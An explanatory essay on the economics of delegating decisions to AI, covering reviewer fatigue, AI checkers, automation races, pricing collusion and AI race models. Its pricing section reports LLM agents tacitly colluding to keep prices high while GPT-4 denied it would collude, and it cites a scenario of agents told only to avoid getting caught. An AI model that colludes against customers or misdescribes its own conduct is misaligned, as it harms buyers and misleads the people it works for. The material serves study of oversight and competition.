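The evidence for the scheme comes from tests by Yin and colleagues that used real survey and protein data but simulated reviewers, whose responses to bonuses followed the model. In one test the reviewers responded more weakly, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. A real loan officer might resent the traps or learn to spot them.

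### Two cost curves

The price of review has so far stayed at $10 while the software improved. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on a similar contrast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) They compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result:

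- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A tenfold increase in computing power cuts the cost of automating a task by 90% and leaves the cost of verifying it unchanged. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to show up. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost even if an expert spends only an hour on the file, because someone has to answer for the decision until its result is known.

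More experienced experts need less time to spot a problem, but they charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more. There may also be fewer such experts if AI takes over the junior work they used to train on.

An institution automates a task when the machine costs less than a person's wage, and checks the result when checking costs less than the institution is willing to spend on safety. Tasks therefore fall into four zones, depending on whether they are automated and whether their results are checked.

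| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody properly checks it |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, largely on trust |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and those that were already hard to check end up in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues give corporate strategy as an example of work whose mistakes take too long to show up. An AI could produce a strategy that raises profits this quarter but damages the company five years later. Competent human managers can make the same mistake, but they produce far fewer strategies.

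Where liability is weak, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate without verification and leave the risk to everyone else, much as the bank did when it bore only a fifth of the damage.

This argument is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues do not measure either curve, and their main model takes wages, safety budgets and the growth of computing power as given. Their prediction that unverified work will spread assumes that verification will keep requiring human time, which is more plausible in some fields than in others. They point out that people can safely use an AI's mathematical proof or predicted protein structure without understanding how the AI found it, because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. They also think that better monitoring tools, simulated practice for trainees and stricter liability could move many tasks back into the safe zone.

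### What happens to reviewers' attention

In the models, reviewers weigh effort against reward. Psychology gives a second reason to expect their attention to fade, since people find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and describes two problems. Approval fatigue sets in when an AI agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The paper also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because people who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they would need to correct it.

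Their paper argues a position from other people's studies. Anthropic has published an experiment with numbers. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask programmers for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In the study, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never actually ran.)

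The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people tested at different points, and doesn't show whether individual testers became less careful as they tired.

These figures considerably change the error rate at which review breaks even. A $10 review that catches half of all $1,000 errors breaks even at an error rate of 2%. If it catches 13.6% of them, the break-even rate rises to 7.4%, and if it catches 5%, to 20%. An institution that budgets for an alert reviewer may get almost no benefit from the review if the reviewer is tired.

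The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that frequent approvals work badly. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not destroy their own files. People may take more care with a real company's database.

Figures from ordinary use suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem willing to exercise judgement when a decision is large enough to be worth thinking about, which suggests that asking them fewer questions, about larger decisions, would make better use of their attention.

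Many programmers avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Because the study only looked at reported problems, its figures don't measure how often automatic approval ends well. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time.

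Outside programming, the effects are often smaller. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave their own estimates before making 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of assessments), while good advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times. Under time pressure, the harmful reversals produced larger errors but were no more common.

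The effort needed to make a correction also matters, as the economic models assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to fix a wrong one when fixing it took extra work. A bank should therefore expect its officers to approve most of the loans its software recommends if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written paragraph.

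People do not always defer to machines, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. Both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to follow incorrect advice. Participants judged one picture at a time, and the experiment did not test whether they would overlook a problem the AI failed to mention. Still, it is evidence that a reviewer who trusts the software too little can reduce accuracy, so the bank may spend $10 on a review that makes a good decision worse.

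Some remedies cost little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. According to the same research literature, explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, though they help when they make the answer easy to check. A bank that asked its officers to judge each file first would lose much of the saving, because they would be doing the whole job again. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, job rotation and planted errors, with a rest for any reviewer who misses one. All of these measures make review more effective, but most also add to its cost.

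### Using AI to check AI

If human review is expensive and unreliable, an institution could give the reviewer's job to another AI system. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a system in March, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated checker examines each action before the agent takes it, letting safe ones through and blocking those that look destructive or irreversible. The user has to approve actions again only if the checker blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

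In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own settings.

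An AI checker that costs 10 cents per decision and catches 89% of errors would pay for itself at an error rate of about 0.01% when each error does $1,000 of damage. That would move a lot of work back into the affordable column of Catalini and colleagues' table. But AI checking can cost much more for complicated work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes the latest AI judges as accurate but very expensive, like human inspection.

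Catalini and colleagues object that the checker and the system it checks may share blind spots. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of its decisions and a checker catches 89% of errors in general. If the checker's misses were unrelated to the agent's errors, only 0.22% of decisions would be wrong and go unnoticed. But if both systems were trained on similar data, the checker may miss the same cases the agent gets wrong. A checker that caught only half of the agent's errors would let 1% through, more than four times as many, while the institution still believed the figure was 0.22%. In their model, checking AI with AI can make more work look verified while the systems drift further from what people want. They assume this correlation without measuring it.

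Anthropic's 89% figure comes from dangerous commands that the researchers chose, so it measures how well the checker recognises hazards that people thought of. It is weaker evidence of how well the checker would catch mistakes that Claude itself would be inclined to make, which a checker from the same company might also miss. A bank could reduce this risk by using a checker from a different developer, or by testing the checker on the agent's own past mistakes.

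Keeping a person as a third line of defence would have added little in this experiment. The human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through. At the rate they stopped the other commands, they would have stopped about 17. The numbers are small, but the commands that got past the AI seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At $10 per review and $1,000 of damage per error, their reviews would cost more than they saved even if every command were dangerous. If each error did $1 million of damage, the reviews would be worth the money once about one command in 570 was dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

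## Pressure from rivals who automate

The calculations so far left out the bank's competitors. A bank that keeps its loan officers may lose customers to one that lets software decide. Competition can spread delegation through selection, in which firms that delegate outgrow firms that don't, whatever their managers intend. It can also work through strategic response, in which managers delegate because of what their rivals do or may do.

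### Selection

Suppose software decides half of a country's loans, and loan officers at other banks decide the rest. If the automated banks grow by 8% a year and the others by 3%, the software's share of lending will reach 72% after 20 years, even though no bank has changed how it makes decisions. If the automated banks grow by only 4%, the share will reach 55%.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects natural selection to shape AI as a whole, arguing that AI systems meet its conditions: they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. In a scenario that Hendrycks calls speculative, companies check their AI systems' work carefully at first, but drop the checks after months or years without needing to correct anything. They then give the systems open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes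 lose out to their rivals.

Hendrycks thinks competition could also favour less scrupulous systems. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught, so it may earn less for its owner.

Selection works only if delegation gives firms an advantage that customers or investors reward. Firms can gain that advantage without making better decisions. In the earlier loan example, less accurate software saved the bank $13.50 per application because applicants bore most of the damage. An automated bank could cut its fees by up to that amount and win customers. If banks had to bear all the damage, competition would favour those that kept their loan officers.

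Selection among competitors also works only if customers can leave. Australia's welfare department had no rival, so such selection can't explain Robodebt. Selection can also be slow. Companies usually take years to grow or fail, although Hendrycks points out that AI systems could pass through many generations in minutes.

Data on American firms that use AI to set prices are consistent with the selection story but don't establish it. The Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, linked firms' job advertisements to their accounts. A rise of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs predicted just over 1% more growth in sales during the period studied, and nearly 3% more growth in employment. But *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, so the adopters might have grown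 faster anyway. Job advertisements are also a rough measure of adoption. Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, according to the Kansas City Fed (2026), but as a consultancy it may well hire people for these jobs to work on its clients' prices.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Automation can spread much faster when managers copy their rivals than when competition drives out firms that don't automate, because a manager can copy a rival long before going out of business. Managers don't need proof that automation gives an advantage before they respond. A bank has a reason to automate if it expects a rival's software to attract its borrowers or investors and its own software to win them back. If borrowers choose their bank for other reasons, the rival's software puts little pressure on it, though managers sometimes imitate each other without measuring any gain.

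Firms that each respond sensibly to competition can still end up worse off together. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could happen with layoffs. In its model, identical firms in an industry each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task eliminates one worker's job. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales across the industry.

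Their illustrative numbers are easier to follow if a worker's wage for a task is $100:

- AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70. This is s.
- The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and is left $70 short.
- Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. This is ℓ.
- Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The extra cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. This $100 is k.

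In general, ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost wages workers recover, and λ is the share of their income they spend on the industry's products.

The firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole $70 saving but bears only 1/N of the $35 loss. It goes on automating until the cost of fitting in the next task uses up what it would gain:

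share automated = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and automate a share (s − ℓ)/k of tasks, which is 35%. With very many rivals, ℓ/N is close to zero and each firm automates 70%.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
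| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 | $53.45 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

Both amounts are averages over all tasks, including those that people still do. In the last row, each firm saves an average of $49 per task in wages, but spends $24.50 integrating the AI and loses $24.50 in sales. Its profit is the same as if no firm had automated, and workers have lost almost half their income. Profit and workers' income are both higher under a monopolist, because it bears all the sales lost through its automation.

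Foreseeing all this doesn't help the firms. Automating 70% is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do. A firm that stopped at 35% would give up about $6 per task and still suffer the loss of sales its rivals caused.

In the basic model, each firm would automate 70% even if it knew that every rival would stop at 35%, so the firms are not really reacting to each other. Rivals matter because they absorb most of the lost sales. Firms face more direct pressure in an extension of the model where AI also produces more than a worker does. A firm that automates more than its rivals can then take some of their market share, so all of them automate further, and each ends up with the share it started with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same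 place.

### Why agreements fail, and the case for a tax

The firms could try to agree on restraint. If half the firms in a very large market did so, they would take half the lost sales into account and automate 52.5%, while the rest stayed at 70%. Each member would earn more by quietly leaving the agreement. The others might not notice, because a firm's rate of automation is hard to see from outside. Even if they did, they could not easily undo an investment the firm had already made.

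The temptation to automate is clearest when AI is easy to use for every task but saves little. Suppose there are two firms, AI saves $20 per task, and each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. A firm gains $2.50 by automating a task because it bears only half of the lost sales, or $17.50. It also loses $17.50 when its rival automates a task. Both firms therefore automate everything, and each ends up $15 per task worse off than if neither had automated.

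Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on other firms:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With very many firms, the tax is about $35. It halves the saving from automating a task, so each firm stops at 35%. If the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each would gain the full $6.13 per task. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, which would help workers recover more of their lost wages and so reduce the tax needed later.

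Other policies they examine leave the incentive to automate in place or only weaken it. A 20% tax on profits would not change how much a firm automates, because the choice that maximises its profit also maximises the 80% it keeps. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but a firm would receive the same extra demand whether it automated or not.

The case for the tax depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they all found equally good jobs, the industry would lose no sales and the right tax would be zero. If they found better ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect them to lose income, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

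Another difficulty is that the model measures gains and losses in money. In its basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers prices, and anyone who still has an income can buy more with it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this gain in the version with more productive AI, and caution that their result there doesn't show that better AI makes society poorer overall. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

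### From jobs to decisions

The AI Layoff Trap models jobs and consumer demand and does not directly address authority over decisions. A bank can replace its clerks with software while its managers keep making every important decision, or it can let software approve loans without laying anyone off.

The argument applies to delegation only if delegation causes a loss that grows as more institutions delegate, and each institution keeps most of the saving from its own delegation while bearing only a small part of the loss. Suppose 20 banks use similar lending software, which might stop lending at all of them at once in a downturn. Each delegated decision saves a bank $10 but adds $30 to the banks' combined expected losses, which they share equally. A bank that delegates a decision bears $1.50 of that loss, so it gains $8.50. If all 20 delegate, each loses $20 per decision.

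A gradual loss of human control might follow this pattern if every delegation made AI systems a little harder for everyone to correct. But that loss is much harder to estimate than a lost wage. It might also stay close to zero until a great many institutions had delegated, whereas sales in the model fall with every layoff.

A tax on delegating decisions to AI would also be harder to collect than a tax on automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records, but a bank could avoid a delegation tax by keeping one officer who approves whatever the software proposes.

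The layoff model also assumes that the firms themselves suffer, which gives them a reason to want a way out. If the harm from delegation falls on customers instead, firms may be happy for their rivals to delegate as well.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software is a good test because many firms have fully delegated the decision to it. Developers of such software say that a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

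Clark, Ershov and two other researchers studied German petrol stations. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to the stations in 2017. Germany requires stations to report every price change immediately, so the team had detailed price records for the whole country.

The records did not show which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each one set its prices, such as more price changes per day, faster reactions to rivals, or different responses to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

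Stations that buy the software may also have better managers, who could raise profits without it. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was supporting it, because a decision at headquarters should have little to do with the manager of any one station.

On this basis, adoption raised the average station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. The increase came only from stations with competitors nearby. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted.

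An earlier version of the paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), looks more closely at markets with two stations. If only one station adopted a pricing program, average margins did not change. If both did, margins rose by about 38% and prices by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs had to learn. Stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, so undercutting was no longer profitable.

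The estimates depend partly on how the researchers identified adopters. The earlier version of the paper used somewhat different signs of adoption, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average rise in margins of only 9%. Both versions found a similar, much larger rise in markets where every station adopted. The researchers could not see whether competing stations had bought the same program, and they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

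Pricing software gives firms a different incentive from the one in the layoff model, where each firm would prefer its rivals not to automate. A petrol station with pricing software should benefit if the station across the road buys some too, because both can then charge more. The two owners would have no wish to agree on restraint, and drivers would pay the higher prices.

The higher margins may also give owners a reason to keep people out of pricing decisions. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm gains little from undercutting its rivals if they respond at once. If a manager had to approve each price change, the response might take hours, and a rival that had cut its price could win customers in the meantime.

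Competition law has trouble with pricing programs that keep prices high, because authorities usually look for communication between firms, and in most countries a firm breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

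### Language models as price-setters

Companies have begun to use more general AI for pricing. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. These deployments are recent, so the evidence about competition between language models comes from simulated markets.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit but did not suggest cooperating, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 still settled on prices above the competitive level (the level at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price).

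In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Average prices and profits were both about 22% above the competitive level. A monopolist controlling both products would have set prices 31% above that level.

Small changes in wording affected prices. Instructions that stressed profit again led to higher prices than instructions mentioning that a lower price usually sells more. The agents also set higher prices after the researchers inserted notes about avoiding a price war into the agents' plans. A shopkeeper might not know this was happening. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

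High prices are easier to sustain when the sellers are alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and varied the competitors.

| Competing sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents seeking long-run profit | 22% |
| One seeking long-run profit, one seeking immediate profit | 10% |
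| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three agents seeking long-run profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The price rise with three sellers is surprising, but with five the agents failed to keep prices high. Differences in the models' ability had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Keppo and colleagues conclude that regulators could protect customers by limiting data-sharing and encouraging firms to use different algorithms.

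Selection could also benefit customers. When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the instructions that stressed profit and the other the instructions that mentioned selling more, the second charged less and earned more. If firms copied the more profitable agent, fewer might use the one that kept prices higher.

A further experiment, in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), examined what a firm gains by switching to a language model before its rivals do. It simulated a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Many older pricing programs eventually drive prices down almost to cost in such a market, but those that learn only from their own profits need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years.

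Language models adapted much faster and earned more than pricing programs that learned by experimenting, partly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used their rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. A seller's incentive to switch to a language model therefore depends on what its competitors already use.

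Once both sellers had switched, prices depended on how they had set up their agents. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 rounds competed prices down towards cost.

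## Winner-take-all prizes and the AI companies

In a winner-take-all market, the leader gets most of the reward even if its lead is small, so a firm that falls slightly behind can lose nearly everything. A petrol station that charges slightly more than its neighbour, by contrast, loses only some of its customers. Firms in a winner-take-all market therefore have a stronger reason to drop any human check that slows them down. AI companies have said that an early lead in their own field could become a lasting one, and they are handing AI systems much of the research that produces new AI.

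### What a small lead is worth

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses a standard formula for contests to describe how much a lead matters. If two firms have products of strength x₁ and x₂, the first firm can expect this share of the prize:

x₁^α ÷ (x₁^α + x₂^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. If α is close to zero, the firms get nearly equal shares whatever their strengths, and if it is very large, the stronger firm gets almost everything.

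Suppose two equally strong AI companies compete for a market worth $10 billion. One could skip a safety review and use the time to make its product 10% stronger. Skipping the review would add a 5% chance of an accident that costs the company $10 billion, an average loss of $500 million.

| α | Share with a 10% stronger product | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | $0.24 billion |
| 3 | 57.1% | $0.71 billion |
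| 30 | 94.6% | $4.46 billion |

The company does better to keep the review at α = 1 and to skip it at α = 3. At α = 30, it would skip the review even if the chance of an accident were 44%. The review protects the company equally well in each case, but the reward for being slightly ahead grows with α.

If both companies skip the review, neither gets ahead, and each is $500 million worse off than if both had kept it. At α = 3, skipping is still a dominant strategy, because a company that kept its review while its rival skipped would lose $710 million in revenue.

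### A model of the race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that only one team can win. It has these parts:

- There are n teams. Chance gives each one a capability, c, between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
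- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Enmity (e) ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

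What the teams do depends on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε·s·e/μ. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

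s = μ/(e·n), or complete safety if μ is at least e·n

With two teams at full enmity and μ = 2, both choose complete safety. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by cutting safety, but the same cut still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x chooses

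s = x/(e·n − e + 1), or complete safety if that is more than 1

Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks, since a strong team can expect to win without doing so.

In the last case every team knows every capability, and the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success, nearly 20%, to losing. The leader can discourage this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, at which point the second team would need to drop every precaution to win. In general the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to complete safety.

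The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk unless it is already zero, and a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. Two evenly matched teams that know nothing about each other can both be careful, but once they know how close they are, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

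Both patterns have exceptions when teams know only their own capabilities. If skill matters little and enmity is low, letting teams see each other's capabilities can make the race safer. With two teams, enmity of e = 0.5 and skill importance of μ = 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42%. If skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

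These percentages come from the formulas, and no one has measured μ or e for real AI companies. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, that teams choose their precautions once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It applies to delegation if human checks on research are one of the precautions that slow a company down. A company could then want those checks and still drop them because a rival is close behind.

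### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Polborn's model leads to the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser limits make the technology more competitive for the prize. If any developer exceeds a hidden threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe, so the danger depends on the least cautious developer.

A developer that is stricter than the others reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the developers therefore end up with equally loose limits, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose. If everyone else has dropped all limits, a developer's best response is to do the same, so having no limits at all is always one possible outcome. Polborn focuses on the safest outcome that the developers could sustain.

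In Polborn's numerical example, the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With two developers and α = 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%. At α = 30 it rises to 42%, even though the developers value the prize the same. A single developer would run no risk, because it would get the prize anyway.

Adding a third developer slightly lowers the risk, from 6.7% to 6.1% at α = 3. In most externality problems, such as the lost sales in the layoff model, each firm bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of firms rises. But here each developer bears the full harm of a catastrophe, no matter how many developers there are. A slightly stronger product is also less likely to beat several rivals than to beat one.

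Polborn then worked with two University of Chicago political economists on a model in which more competition makes AGI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms divide the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

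| | Prize | Source of the danger | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One winner | The winner's precautions | Usually more danger |
| Polborn | A contest between all the products | The least cautious developer | Less danger, beyond two |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | One winner | The split between speed and safety | More danger |

The models therefore don't show whether a regulator should prefer two AI companies or ten. In all of them, though, rivalry itself creates danger that a single careful developer would avoid.

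The Chicago model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, but has a 50% chance of instead causing a disaster that costs everyone 200. Building it is worth −50 on average. If nine rivals are racing anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −100. If it joins and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, it can expect −95. The expected loss from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the rivalry between the United States and China in a similar way, to explain why both are speeding up investment when, under standard theory, such uncertainty should make investors wait.

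Whether restricting firms' computing power or other resources reduces the risk of doom depends on the same threshold. In the Chicago model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk on one side of the threshold and increase it on the other. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because a firm can spend more on both speed and safety. Wioletta Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

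A firm might not want to race if its own AI could cause the disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whether a firm should race depends on whose AI is dangerous. Suppose there are two firms, and the chance of a disaster costing each of them 200 is 30% whether one races or both do. The winner gets 100 if there is no disaster, and if neither firm races, each earns 40 from safer products. A firm whose rival has stopped can expect 10 from racing and 40 from stopping, so it stops. If its rival races, it can expect −25 from racing and −60 from stopping, so it races too. Neither choice is better in both cases, and the firms could end the race by promising to stop if each believed the other.

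### Is AI a winner-take-all market?

Markets tend to have a single winner when a firm can serve extra customers almost for free and each customer makes the product more useful to the others, as on a social network. AI models only partly fit this description. They are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but each answer uses computing power, and a business can buy from several suppliers or switch when a better model appears.

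Leads among AI companies have also been short, and a company that is a few months behind can evidently still have a business. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that only a few months usually separate the top American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. It approached the performance of the leading American models at a lower cost, according to Quartz (2026).

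The argument for a winner-take-all prize is mainly about the future. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, a small lead could grow by itself. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" (cited in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). A company can't show this from past sales, but it may act on it anyway. A lead of the same length also matters more as research speeds up. If progress doubles in speed everywhere, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

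In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that supporters of racing overestimate how much the winner would gain, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives. If this is right, companies are accepting the risks of a winner-take-all race for an ordinary commercial prize. In the earlier example, a company that believed α was 30 when it was really 1 would skip a $500 million safeguard to gain $240 million.

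### Delegating AI research to AI

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems". Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call this process "handoff". They divide it into three parts: AI agents can carry out research, review other agents' work, or decide what to research and what to release.

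AI companies have gone furthest in having AI carry out the work. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

Code is only part of research, so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure AI involvement in all of its AI research and development, on a scale from none to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any task that Anthropic measured.

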